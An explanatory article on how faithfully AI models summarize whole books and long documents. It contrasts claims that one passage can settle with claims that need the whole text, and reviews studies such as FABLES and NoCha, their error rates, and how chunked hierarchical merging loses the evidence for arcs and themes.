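# Unfaithful claims about the whole of a long document in AI summaries

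## Claims that one passage can settle and claims that need the whole document

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can summarize an entire novel, court file or research report in a page, and many people read only the summary. A person with the document at hand could check some of the summary's claims in a minute, such as that the heroine works for a newspaper or that the trial enrolled 240 patients. Other claims describe the document as a whole, such as that the heroine grows disillusioned or that the case for the drug weakens as the report goes on. To check one of these, a person may have to read the whole document.

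### Sources, claims and faithfulness

The source is the document that a model summarizes. A claim is one statement from the summary, worded so that a reader can judge it true or false on its own. Researchers usually have a language model split a summary or an answer into claims, with instructions on what counts as one. The instructions in *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for checking machine answers about scientific papers, are typical. Each claim must make a single checkable assertion, accurately repeat the text it comes from, and make sense without the surrounding sentences. For *FABLES*, a study in which people judged summaries of books they had already read, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) told the extracting model to name everybody in full, give each claim its time, place and causal setting where possible, and keep each claim to two sentences at most.

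None of these rules limits how much of the source a claim covers. For example, the *FABLES* procedure produced the claim that a novel explores themes of love and loyalty. That claim is short and self-contained, but it covers every chapter.

A claim is faithful if the source supports it and unfaithful if the source contradicts it or contains no support for it, whether or not the claim is true. If a company's annual report overstates its profit, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful, and one that silently corrects it is not. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one summary called Hannah Grace's novel *Wildfire* the first in its series. The reader rejected the claim, noting that the book doesn't mention its place in the series and that it is in fact the second. Calling it the second would have been true but still unfaithful.

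People who know a story well find it hard to judge claims about it by the text alone. For the NoCha collection in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers of 67 books wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, and the reader who took *The Great Gatsby* mixed up parts of the novel with parts of the film. The same problem came up in *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025), where readers decided whether an invented back story for a character fits the original novel. During trials, the team added a rule that only the novel counts, not adaptations or the historical people behind the characters.

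### Evidence scope

Evidence scope is how much of the source a reader needs to settle a claim. Karpinska and colleagues used a three-step scale: one or two sentences, a single continuous passage, or reasoning over the full book. *FENICE* (2024), a paper on scoring summaries automatically, gives an example of the middle step. The claim that regular exercise contributes to overall well-being needs two neighbouring sentences to support it, one on mental health and one on chronic disease and the heart.

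A local claim is one that a sentence or a continuous passage can settle. Some systems handle only local claims. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a method for summarizing several documents at once in which every claim comes with one word-for-word quotation, and the program drops any claim whose quotation it cannot find in the document. No single quotation can settle a claim about a document's overall meaning.

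A whole-document claim is one that a reader can settle only by combining evidence from separate parts of the source, often many of them, or by knowing that something appears nowhere in it. On the NoCha scale, even a claim that depends on two passages in distant chapters counts as needing the full book, since no continuous passage contains both.

Someone who has read only the summary of a document can check a local claim by looking up one page. No single page is enough to check a whole-document claim, because other passages may disprove it even when one quotation seems to support it.

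Researchers can test, at least roughly, whether a claim needs more than one passage. *Narrative World Model* (2026), a paper on software memory for long fiction, keeps a question in its question set only if the 360-word chunk that a search ranks highest cannot support the answer. A second language model must then classify the answer as depending on at least two chapters. This second check is needed because the search may rank the wrong chunk first, which would make a question that one passage can answer look as if it needed several.

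### The kinds of whole-document claim

Claims about development are the most familiar kind that one passage can't settle. In a study by Kim and colleagues, a summary of Rebecca Ross's fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, includes the claim that the heroine "evolves from a correspondent to a key player in the war". To check it, a reader needs an early state, a later one, and enough of what lies between to know that the change lasted. Similarly, checking a claim such as "The ministry's line on asylum hardened between 2015 and 2020" requires documents from both ends of the period, and from the middle as well if the line softened for a while in 2018.

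A claim about how a relationship develops also needs the whole document, because both people change. In the models' summaries of *Divine Rivals*, two competitors at a newspaper write to each other without knowing it, meet again near the front, fall in love and marry. A reader who read only one of these stages would understand it correctly but have a poor picture of the relationship as a whole.

A document may state clearly what a character does but leave the motive to be inferred. One summary said that a character called Charlie Brown goes back to New York to confront Harry Taylor over an infidelity. The reader objected to the stated motive: "He is not there to confront Harry."

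Claims about frequencies and trends require counting. Karpinska and colleagues cite a question, from an earlier collection of questions about novels, about how many times a character called Bran jumped off and ran. Each jump is easy to find, but no sentence gives the total. Claims about trends also require breaking the count down by period.

Claims of absence contain words like "never", "none" or "not until". One false claim in NoCha is about Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect*, in which a literary festival takes place aboard a train. According to the claim, none of the writers on the train went on the excursion to the gorge, because they had to stay for a festival event. The writers who were there for the festival did stay, but Juliet went, and readers learn later that she is also an accomplished writer who was originally invited to the festival.

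Quotations most visibly fail as evidence for claims about themes. One reader in the *FABLES* study, having read the book, could tell at once whether it grappled with the scars of colonialism, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it because the themes were more often implicit than explicit. Another reader remarked that for claims about style and intent, an accurate citation would be the whole book. Kim and colleagues agree, and add that citing an entire book as evidence is trivial. They also found that the quotations readers did supply often had too little context for someone who had not read the book to judge the claim.

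Checking a claim about a text's structure also takes the whole document. A model described one novel as non-linear, with flashbacks and switches between alternate worlds or viewpoints, and the reader rejected this because the narrative is largely linear. No single flashback or chapter in chronological order could settle whether the narrative is largely linear.

The last type is the overall conclusion, which is easy to mistake for a claim that one passage can settle, because many documents contain a sentence that begins "We conclude". If the claim is that a report's writers conclude the programme worked, that sentence settles it. If the claim is that the report's findings show the programme worked, the sentence is only one piece of evidence, and the tables, caveats and appendix also matter. Summaries switch freely between the two wordings.

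### What confirms a claim and what refutes it

The evidence a claim needs depends partly on its subject and partly on its logical form. A claim can also be easy to confirm but hard to refute, or the reverse.

| Form of the claim | Enough to confirm it | Enough to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| X happens at least once | One passage in which X happens | The whole source, or one passage that rules X out |
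| X never happens | The whole source | One passage in which X happens |
| X happens in most cases | X in more than half of all cases | X absent from half of the cases or more |
| X happens increasingly often | Rates from successive stretches that rise | Rates from successive stretches that do not |
| A does X because of M | Signs of M, and no later reversal | A passage that shows a different motive, or a whole source without any sign of M |

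One summary of R. F. Kuang's *Yellowface* says that a dead novelist's mother confronts June, the narrator, after discovering that June sold the daughter's manuscript. If the book had such a scene, that scene alone would confirm the claim. The book has no such scene, but a reader has to know the whole novel to reject the claim. Invented events are therefore hard to expose, because anyone who suspects one has to check the whole document first.

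A single passage can refute a claim if it states a fact that excludes the claim. One summary had a character called Alex attend a gathering at Victor's house, but the book puts the gathering at Helen's. Yu and colleagues call this a local contradiction. In one of their examples, an invented back story has Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, born in London, but the novel introduces him as born in Cambridge. This kind of refutation works for details such as dates, places and parentage, but is less often possible for what a character feels or wants. Readers in *PRELUDE* found that 361 back stories contradicted their novels. They looked for a single contradicting detail first and found one in 94 cases. In the other 267, they had to argue from the plot, the character's motivation or the tone of the whole novel. Language models invented these back stories, and errors in summaries may divide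 differently.

Confirming that something never happens in a book requires the whole text, but one counterexample can refute it. A reader may still have to know the rest of the book to recognise the counterexample. In one mystery, Juliet goes on the gorge trip, which refutes the claim that "none of the writers" went, but only a reader who knows that she writes would notice. Another false claim about the same mystery is that no hint of how the first victim dies appears until chapter 11. The narrator hints at it earlier when he remarks that the inspiration for his book would come from a drink with the man, but a reader can recognise the hint only after learning that the man was poisoned.

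To confirm that something never appears in a document, a checker has to read the whole document and decide what would count as an appearance. In one of the invented back stories in *PRELUDE*, Abbé Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studies an Indian medical text that becomes the basis for his later expertise in toxicology. The stated reason for rejecting the story is that Faria never shows any expertise in medicine or toxicology. In the novel, however, he directs his own treatment during a seizure, down to the number of drops, with a remedy that a famous physician had prepared for him. Most readers would probably consider this a patient's knowledge and accept the "never", but a checker can make that judgment only after noticing the scene.

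Checking a claim that something is absent usually takes the whole document, but one passage is enough if it explicitly states the absence. If a trial report contains the sentence "No serious adverse events occurred", a summary that repeats it is faithful, even if the sentence is false. If the report does not mention serious adverse events, it does not support the claim that none occurred.

Checking a claim that uses "mostly" or "increasingly" requires counting. Suppose a committee's minutes record 40 votes, and a summary says the chair sided with industry in most of them. A checker can confirm this after finding 21 votes in which the chair did so, or reject it after finding 20 in which the chair did not, but either way must know that there were 40 in total. If the chair sided with industry in 10 of 15 votes in the first year and 12 of 25 in the second, the total is 22 of 40, and "mostly"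 is correct. "Increasingly" would be true of the number of pro-industry votes, which rose from 10 to 12, but false of their share, which fell from 67 to 48 per cent. A checker could not discover this from the minutes of one meeting or from a few striking votes.

A checking method can end up suited to only one logical form of claim without anyone intending it. The *FENICE* formula compares a claim with every run of a fixed number of consecutive sentences and keeps the highest score. This tests whether some passage supports the claim, which is the right test for a claim that something happens at least once. It doesn't work for a claim that something never happens, because a passage that refutes the claim does not lower a high score from another passage. *FENICE* also includes a comparison of the claim with the whole document at once, which in principle avoids the problem.

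The asymmetry shows up faintly when readers mark how much of a book they need to check a claim. Karpinska and colleagues had readers mark each claim separately in 121 pairs from eight books. The readers judged that 47.1 per cent of the false claims needed the full book, against 38.0 per cent of the true ones. The gap is only eleven claims, and they considered the two distributions comparable. The design of the pairs probably shrinks the gap. Each false claim differs from its true partner only in a detail about the same event, so the passage that confirms one will usually refute the other. In 87.6 per cent of pairs, the two claims received the same mark. A false claim in an ordinary summary has no true partner to help the checker find the relevant passage.

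### Iris Winnow, Roman Kitt and the fog

*Divine Rivals* runs to about 106,000 words. The first claim in the summary by Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, is that Iris Winnow works at the Oath Gazette, a newspaper in the city of Oath. One sentence from an early newsroom scene can settle this claim. It is true only of the opening, though, because in GPT-4's summary of the same novel she resigns after her mother's death and joins another paper, the Inkridden Tribune, as a war correspondent. Her resignation would refute the claim "Iris Winnow works at the Gazette throughout", but someone reading only a summary that left it out would have no reason to doubt the claim.

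In the summary by Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, her rival Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader who checked this claim rejected it because Roman is not under pressure and his father bribes people to get him his dream job. A single passage can establish the bribery because it is an event, but the reader drew on the entire novel to conclude that there was no pressure.

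A person without that knowledge could be misled by genuine passages. According to the Claude summary, Roman's father arranges his engagement to a woman called Elinor Little. Someone who found that part of the book would see a father steering his son's life and might well accept the claim about the business. The bribe is good evidence against that claim, since a man who buys his son the post he wants is unlikely to be pushing him into a different one. But fathers in novels change their minds, so ruling the claim out requires reading the other chapters. Kim and colleagues classify this claim under the state of a character, alongside others that a single sentence would refute. Their categories sort claims by subject, not by how much of the book is needed to check them.

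The example that opens the NoCha paper, from Stuart Turton's *The Last Murder at the End of the World*, is more misleading, because the obvious passage supports the wrong answer. Niema, a teacher and scientist, takes her students to a place called world's end and tells them that the fog there kills anything it touches. The false claim in the pair is that her extensive research into the fog backs this statement, while the true claim is that she is lying.

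A reader who has only the scene sees a teacher warning children about the fog and has no reason to doubt her. The scene leaves out that Niema's research had made the students and the other villagers immune before the events of the book. Her warning is therefore false, and she knows it because she made them immune. The false claim is clever because it is right that she studied the fog, and that research is what makes her warning a lie.

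Reading more on the same subject does not necessarily help. Near the end of the novel another of the island's elders, Thea, runs for Blackheath knowing that the fog will kill her before she arrives. The fog does kill some people, so someone who searched the book for deaths in the fog would come away more confident in Niema's honesty. Two passages, the lesson and the disclosure about immunity, may be enough to settle the claim, but only someone who knows the book could pick them out. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a method for checking machine answers against a supplied text that allows for this problem. A first pass judges each claim against separate chunks, and a second pass rereads the full text. The full text may override a chunk that seemed to support the claim, resolve an apparent contradiction, or show that the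 evidence for a claim is spread across several chunks when no single chunk supports it.

Niema's lesson also shows what taking a character's word involves. The readers in *PRELUDE* had to treat what characters tell each other as fact unless the novel later explicitly reveals a deception. Without this rule, anyone could explain away any contradiction as a lie, but the rule also means that a reader can't be sure a line of dialogue counts as fact until the end of the novel.

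### Indirect reasoning is a different matter

Indirect reasoning means reaching a verdict by inference over more than one step, when no single statement in the source decides it. Claims that need the whole document often need indirect reasoning too, as with Niema, but a claim can need either one without the other.

In Stevenson's train mystery, a publisher named Wyatt apologizes to the narrator, who at first does not understand why. Shortly afterwards, the text heavily implies that Wyatt is apologizing for a bad review he believes one of his authors wrote. The reader has to infer this, but the evidence is close together. By contrast, the evidence for the question about Bran is explicit but scattered across the novel. Yu and colleagues list dependence on scattered evidence and depth of reasoning as separate requirements for a good test of long reading, and they class counting as shallow reasoning.

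In *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues call the reasoning behind a rejection direct if it takes one step and indirect if it takes more than one, but they also count as indirect the cases in which the reader argues that the book simply lacks support for the claim. They put a claim that a retired intelligence officer is portrayed as a skilled assassin in that category because no information in the book really supports it. Rejecting that claim takes hardly any inference, but it requires checking the entire novel. Other claims in the category may depend on two adjacent paragraphs. The share of unfaithful claims that the paper marks as indirect could therefore be higher or lower than the share that needs the whole document.

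How much of a document a claim depends on is different from how hard the claim is to check. When Karpinska and colleagues had second readers check a sample of the NoCha claims, one of the few disagreements was over whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three. They had been together for three and engaged for two. Only one sentence in the book mentions this, and the second reader got it wrong.

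## What readers found when they checked book summaries claim by claim

Measuring how often summaries make mistakes about a whole book requires people who know the whole book, so Kim and colleagues hired 14 native English speakers who had already read the books for enjoyment. *FABLES*, the collection of these readers' verdicts, was the first large human evaluation of how faithful machine summaries of whole books are, and it remains the main evidence on the question.

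### How the study worked

The team chose 26 books, 24 of which came out in 2023 or early 2024. Using recent books makes it less likely that a language model met the text, or reviews of it, in its training data and could summarize from memory. The two older books are Elsie Silver's *Flawless* (2022) and Meg Mason's *Sorrow and Bliss* (2020). All 26 are fiction except *The Wager*, a work of history by David Grann. The average length was about 121,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the longest book had almost 244,000.

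In February 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mixtral each summarized every book, producing 130 summaries. All five used hierarchical merging, in which a model summarizes a long text in chunks and then merges the chunk summaries step by step into one. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo could often process a whole book as a single chunk. The summaries averaged just under 600 tokens, about half a per cent of the book's length.

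GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, about 24 per summary. Kim and colleagues checked this step on 20 summaries and found that 3.8 per cent of the sentences were missing from the claims. Most of the missing sentences were generic remarks, such as that a narrative unfolds with intrigue and danger. The readers therefore saw slightly fewer sweeping statements than the summaries contained.

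Each reader worked in a window with the claims on the left and the searchable text of the book on the right. The team told readers to read the entire book closely beforehand and did not expect them to reread it. Readers labeled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported, or impossible to verify. They supported most of their labels with quotations and many with a written reason. After the last claim, they commented on the set of claims as a whole, including any important omissions.

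### How many claims were unfaithful

Claude 3 Opus did best, with about 91 per cent of its claims faithful. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo followed at about 78 per cent, then GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 72 and Mixtral at about 69. These results date from early 2024, and all five models are now several generations old.

The counts of each label give almost the same picture:

| Model | Claims | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Impossible to verify |
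|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 594 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 682 | 78.3% | 15.8% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 563 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 604 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 715 | 68.7% | 17.1% | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| All | 3,158 | 76.7% | 13.2% | 7.9% | 2.2% |

Claude's figure here is about two points below the headline rate, probably because Claude declined to merge its partial summaries of two books, and claims were extracted from its refusals as if they were summaries. For one of the books, Emma Cline's *The Guest*, the reader found none of these claims completely correct. Leaving such claims out would raise the rate.

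For every model, the partly supported claims outnumbered the unfaithful ones, so how a study counts partly supported claims changes the ranking. GPT-4 has nearly the same share of unfaithful claims as Claude. Its share of faithful claims is ten points lower, almost entirely because more of its claims are only partly supported.

A typical summary had two unfaithful claims and three partly supported ones. Only four of the 130 summaries had no faults (five, according to a footnote in the paper). In the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong. None of the four flawless summaries came from Claude, and two came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a single flawless summary is poor evidence of how faithful a model is.

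### What the unfaithful claims were about

Kim and colleagues took 205 unfaithful claims and sorted them by subject and by the kind of reasoning that the reader had used to reject them. They distinguished five subjects:

- State covers the traits, relationships and condition of a character or place. One summary revealed that Phillip Hardwicke, whom everyone believed dead, was alive, but in the book it is Bella Hardwicke.
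- Event covers things that happen, such as a reunion that never takes place.
- Cause or effect includes motives. According to one summary, the discovery of a love story made a character called Jade curious about a house, but the reader pointed out that a dream had done so.
- Introspection covers thoughts and feelings. "Justine doesn't feel guilty" was one reader's entire case against a claim that she did.
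- High-level covers the setting, the way the story is told, and its themes.

A claim can have several of these labels. For example, "Maggie reunites with her old friends and fellow retired spies" describes both an event, the reunion, and a state, the friendship. The reader rejected the claim because Maggie does not reunite with these people. The 205 claims received well over 300 labels, and the percentages below are shares of labels, not of claims.

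| Subject | Share of labels | Direct evidence | Inference | Subjective judgment | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 38.6% | 39.4% | 48.8% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Event | 31.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Cause or effect | 11.2% | 30.6% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| High-level | 11.2% | 16.7% | 55.6% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Introspection | 7.5% | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7% | 0% |

The last four columns show how the readers refuted claims with each label. Overall, they needed indirect reasoning for 50.2 per cent of the rejections and direct reasoning for 36.8 per cent. The rest depended on a subjective judgment or on something outside the book, such as its place in a series.

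Direct evidence was enough to refute 46.5 per cent of the event labels but only 16.7 per cent of the high-level ones, the widest gap between any two types of claim. The high-level figure is six of only 36 labels, so if the team had decided two cases differently, it would be 11 or 22 per cent. Even 22 per cent would be less than half the rate for events, so the gap is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain.

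High-level claims were also the ones that most often depended on subjective judgment. Kim and colleagues give the example of a rejected claim that Forest, Iris Winnow's brother in *Divine Rivals*, is torn between protecting her and confronting his past. The reader answered, "I don't think Forest makes any real effort to confront his past actions". Another careful reader might disagree with that, but would be much less likely to disagree about which Hardwicke is alive.

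Rejecting a claim about a motive or a feeling may also require the whole book, though neither kind of claim counts as high-level. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring how much of the book a rejection depends on when they recorded how each reader's reason related to the claim. The reason contradicted the claim directly in 50.5 per cent of cases and indirectly in 30.1 per cent. In the other 19.4 per cent, the reader argued that the book contained no support for the claim, which requires considering the whole book. Many of the indirect contradictions may have required it too.

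The more faithful summarizers did not consistently make subtler mistakes. Direct evidence refuted 39 per cent of Mixtral's errors, 31 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, 28 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's and 20 per cent of GPT-4's. For Claude, the most faithful of the five models, the share was 67 per cent, though the analysis included only 12 of its errors, eight of them refuted by direct evidence. The analysis found no claim by Claude that the reader rejected for lack of support, while such claims made up 41 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's errors.

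### Are claims about the whole book unfaithful more often?

The study doesn't show whether claims about a whole document are wrong more often than other claims. Half the unfaithful claims needed indirect reasoning, and readers had the most trouble with themes, but neither finding is an error rate. Calculating the error rate for high-level claims requires the total number of such claims, and the paper gives only the number that were unfaithful.

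The number of high-level claims in the study is missing, and it could change whether they were unfaithful more or less often than other claims. The 36 high-level labels belong to at most 36 claims, or 18 per cent of the 205 unfaithful claims that the team analysed. Those 205 are about 6.5 per cent of the study's 3,158 claims. If 300 of the 3,158 were high-level, up to 12 per cent of them would be unfaithful, nearly twice the average. If 800 were, at most 4.5 per cent would be unfaithful, a lower rate than for the other claims.

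Kim and colleagues print all 113 claims from the five summaries of *Divine Rivals*, which allows a rough estimate of the share of high-level claims. By their definition, twelve are plainly high-level, for instance that Iris is the main character or that the story explores blurred lines between good and evil. Another six are borderline, such as the claim that Roman Kitt is a significant character and joins Iris as a war correspondent. So 11 to 16 per cent of the claims are high-level. If the other 25 books were similar, at most 7 to 11 per cent of high-level claims would be unfaithful, a little above the average of 6.5 per cent. This estimate is weak because it extends one fantasy romance to 25 other books.

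The released data do not supply the missing number either. For each claim, the files that Kim and colleagues published give the reader's label, quotations and reasons, but not the kind of claim, so somebody would have to sort the claims first. Agreeing on the categories would be the harder part. The sorting itself is not a large job by the standards of the field, because the 3,158 claims total about 62,500 tokens, half the length of an average book in the study.

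Other researchers have done similar sorting. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) describes a test of book-length reading in which a language model sorts the key facts of a text into three levels. The root is one sentence with the main point, the branches are the stages, relationships and turning points that develop it, and the leaves are specific details. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) shows that labels can be added to an existing collection, since it marked claims from an earlier set of short-story summaries for subjectivity and kinds of ambiguity. If someone sorted the *FABLES* claims by level, they could calculate the share of claims at each level that are unfaithful.

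Even then, the 417 partly supported claims would be a problem, because Kim and colleagues analysed the subjects of only the unfaithful claims. If a summary listed three themes and the novel had only two of them, the natural label would be "partly supported", and the analysis would leave out the mistake. If summaries often get themes wrong in this way, the 11.2 per cent understates the share of faults that concern themes.

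A model can, by contrast, raise its share of faithful claims by being vague, because a claim that fits hundreds of novels is rarely unfaithful to any of them. A reader of *Divine Rivals*, a love story set in a war, would probably not reject the claim that it "explores themes of love, loyalty, and the difficult choices faced by individuals". One reader found most of the claims in a GPT-4 summary true but complained that the summary made "a lot of broad thematic claims" and missed the storyline. In their comments, readers called 38.5 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries vague or generic, the same share of Mixtral's, 23 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's and none of Claude's.

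The study does support the narrower conclusion that a reader can seldom refute an unfaithful high-level claim by pointing to a single fact in the book. This difficulty doesn't show that high-level claims are unfaithful more often than claims about events.

### Verdicts that readers could not back with a quotation

Readers often knew whether a thematic claim was true before they could cite evidence, like the reader who checked the claim about the scars of colonialism. Others had the same trouble with claims about emotions and other abstract matters. Some found partly true claims laborious to check because they had to document both the right and wrong parts.

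Kim and colleagues measured how well the quotations covered the readers' reasons. In a little more than half the cases (the paper gives both 51.6 and 56.1 per cent), the reader had quoted something for every part of the reason. In 34.7 per cent the quotations covered only some of it, and in 7.7 per cent there was no quotation. The reader had found nothing relevant in the book for the unsupported part in 56 per cent of the cases with partial coverage, and nothing relevant at all in every case without a quotation. Together these make up about 27 per cent of all cases. Such a gap is to be expected when a claim is about something the book never mentions, since there is nothing to quote.

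Quoting evidence did not solve the problem either. The readers' evidence averaged about 195 tokens per claim, less than 0.2% of an average book. The claims give full names, but the quoted sentences mostly use "he" and "she", so a reader would have to quote a much longer passage just to include the names. Kim and colleagues concluded that requiring self-contained, sufficient evidence for every claim would make the task much harder and sometimes impossible.

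Finding evidence is slow for texts other than books too. In the annotation project behind *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), two people judged each sentence of a summary, and they spent the most time locating the relevant passages in the document. The team therefore gave them a tool that points to likely passages. Such a tool saves time when there is a passage to find, but it is less help in checking a claim about a theme.

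A missing quotation is therefore weak evidence about whether a claim about themes is faithful. Failing to find a supporting sentence after a real search is a reason to suspect a claim about a date or a job, but it is common for claims about themes even when they are right. A rule that deleted every claim without a supporting quotation would remove both faithful and unfaithful claims about themes.

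### How far to trust the labels

A second reader judged the same claims for only two of the 26 books, because it is difficult and expensive to find several people who have read the same recent novel. The two readers gave the same label to 105 of the 115 claims for these books (91.3 per cent). Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.621. Statisticians conventionally call this substantial agreement.

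The kappa is much lower than the raw percentage because most claims are faithful. Two readers who accept nearly every claim will agree on most of them, even if they disagree about which ones are wrong. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 77 per cent of the claims. If, to simplify, there were only two labels, faithful and not faithful, and both readers found fault equally often, each would have faulted about 15 of the 115 claims, with about ten in common. Of the roughly 20 claims that at least one reader faulted, both would have faulted only about half.

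This matters for the error analysis, which covers only claims that a reader faulted. If a different reader had checked each book, the overall rates would probably have been similar, but a fair number of the errors might have been different. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the ten disagreements were about themes and motives or about plain facts.

Each reader's labels were very consistent across summaries of the same book. For five of the books, the team compared the first and fifth summaries that a reader had judged. Of the 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 had an equivalent in the fifth, and the readers had given both versions the same label in all 46 cases. One such pair, from *Wildfire*, concerned the heroine's distress over her father's lack of interest in her. This suggests that the readers were careful, but it is weaker evidence that their labels were correct, because a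 reader who misunderstood the father when judging the first summary would presumably still misunderstand him when judging the fifth.

The choice of books also limits the results. Twelve of the 26 are romances or partly romances, and most of the others are thrillers, mysteries or fantasy. Only one is non-fiction, so the study provides almost no evidence about summaries of court files or research reports. In those summaries, a claim about the whole document is more likely to concern a trend or an overall finding than a character's change of heart.

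Checking claims one at a time also misses errors caused by omissions. In their general comments, readers complained of important omissions in 52 per cent of Claude's summaries and 85 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. A reader of *Divine Rivals* objected that one summary had missed "a huge plot point", namely that Iris's pen friend Carver and her rival Roman Kitt are the same person. GPT-4 Turbo's summary of the novel has this gap. It says that Iris corresponds with a mysterious figure named Carver and, separately, that Roman becomes her fellow war correspondent. A reader could fairly accept both claims as faithful, but anyone who knew only the summary would think Carver and Roman were two men and misunderstand the central relationship in the book.

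### Human checks of newer summaries

No later study appears to have had readers judge summaries of whole books claim by claim. Kim's list of publications, which runs to 2025, includes no successor to *FABLES*. The best evidence of the gap is in *LongNovel* (2026), a collection for testing how well programs detect errors in summaries of novels. Of the five earlier collections it is compared with, only *FABLES* both deals with errors in summaries and covers texts of 100,000 tokens. NoCha, the collection by Karpinska and colleagues, can't be used to measure how often a summarizer errs, because its claims don't come from summaries.

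*LongNovel* doesn't show this either. Language models did most of the labelling because its team considered human labelling too slow and costly to do throughout. Some of the summaries came from models, and three other models judged them. For the rest, a model planted errors in summaries written by people. Two people then validated 204 summaries from the test set. They agreed much better than the 2024 readers, with a score of 0.902, but their task was easier. Each of them saw a summary with errors next to one without, while a reader in the 2024 study had only the claim, the book and a search box.

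Half the summaries in the *LongNovel* test set contain errors by design, so the proportion doesn't show how often models make them. Each label applies to a whole summary, and a summary counts as free of hallucination if it scores three or more out of five for consistency with the text. The eight kinds of error in the collection include wrong names, wrong numbers, reversed logic and invented events, but none covers a wrong theme or a wrong account of how the story is told.

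*Attention Flows* (2026), the newest comparison of human and machine summaries of novels, matches the sentences of each summary to the chapters they refer to. It covers 150 novels and nine recent models. The matching shows which parts of a story a model selects as important, but not whether its summary is faithful, since a sentence can refer to the right chapter and still misrepresent it. These models may well be more faithful than the five that Kim and colleagues tested, but nobody seems to have had people who know the books check the newer models' summaries.

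## How summarizers come to make false claims about the whole

Most earlier models could not take in a book of 121,000 tokens at once, so people had to cut it up to summarize it. One way to do this is hierarchical merging, which produced the *FABLES* summaries. Another is to go through the book chunk by chunk while revising one running summary. Current models can also summarize the whole text at once. All three methods can lose the evidence for an arc or a theme, at a different point in each.

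### Merging chunk summaries

Hierarchical merging for books goes back to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper that used a version of GPT-3 limited to 2,048 tokens. The model summarized each chunk of a book, then summarized those summaries in groups of about ten, and repeated this until one summary remained. Each step shortened its input by a factor of five to ten. A chunk from chapter 20 doesn't explain who the characters are, so the program also supplied as many earlier summaries as would fit.

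The team trained the model on human-written summaries and on people's choices between pairs of summaries. On 40 popular books from 2020, readers gave over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries six out of seven, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries.

Later models could merge summaries without special training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) needed only three prompts: one for summarizing a chunk, one for merging summaries, and one for merging them with earlier summaries as context. Kim and colleagues reused the *BooookScore* code for *FABLES* and merged neighbouring summaries in pairs.

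GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral summarized books in chunks of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The average book in the study has 121,467 tokens, which makes 60 chunks. Merging the 60 summaries in pairs leaves 30, then 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which takes six rounds and 59 merges. The final summary averages 594 tokens, about 1/200 the length of the book. If it drew equally on every chunk, each would contribute about ten tokens, or seven or eight words.

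Suppose, to simplify, that every intermediate summary is also about 600 tokens long. Each chunk's summary is less than a third as long as the chunk, and each merge halves the length of the text being merged. During a merge, the model's input includes two summaries and perhaps some earlier ones, but never the book. If the first summary of a chunk omits something, the model can't recover it later except by guessing.

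The model may also merge related passages very late. After five rounds, two summaries are left, one of chunks 1 to 32 and the other of chunks 33 to 60. The model therefore merges a scene in chunk 5 with its reversal in chunk 50 only in the last round, after shortening each six times. The same is true of neighbouring pages on either side of the cut between chunks 32 and 33. The program supplies earlier summaries as context, which reduces this problem, but those summaries have been shortened in the same way.

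### Where the evidence for an arc gets lost

In a hypothetical novel, Hanna gradually stops trusting her brother Piet. In chunk 6 she gives him the only key to their shop. In chunk 19 she counts the till after he leaves, and in chunk 33 she tells him the wrong time for a meeting with the bank. The shop burns down in chunk 41, and in chunk 48 she leaves town without a word to him.

The summary of chunk 19 may mention the till, but if their father dies in chunk 20, the first merge will probably drop the till. The wrong time for the meeting is just as easy to drop. By the last round, the model may have only the key, the fire and the departure. It has to connect these in a paragraph, and the obvious connection is that Hanna leaves because she has lost the shop. No intermediate summary contained a false statement. The model invented the motive because it had to link the fire and the departure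 without the evidence for the real link.

Wu and colleagues described the first half of this problem. Small details that suggest a build-up of love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a prominent theme. Mysteries are similarly difficult because a detail may become important only much later. The team thought a model could learn better ways to divide up a book, but doubted that this would solve the whole problem.

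A model can also infer too much from a single chunk. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means a dance. The OpenAI model, which had only the passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Later merges would probably keep such an error, since a proposal looks more important to the plot than a dance.

The team's training method did not penalize inherited mistakes. People judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which in the later rounds consisted of other summaries, so a merged summary that accurately repeated an earlier error counted as good. Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any single step, which the team attributed to errors accumulating from one level to the next. The summaries also varied considerably when the team changed only where the program cut the book.

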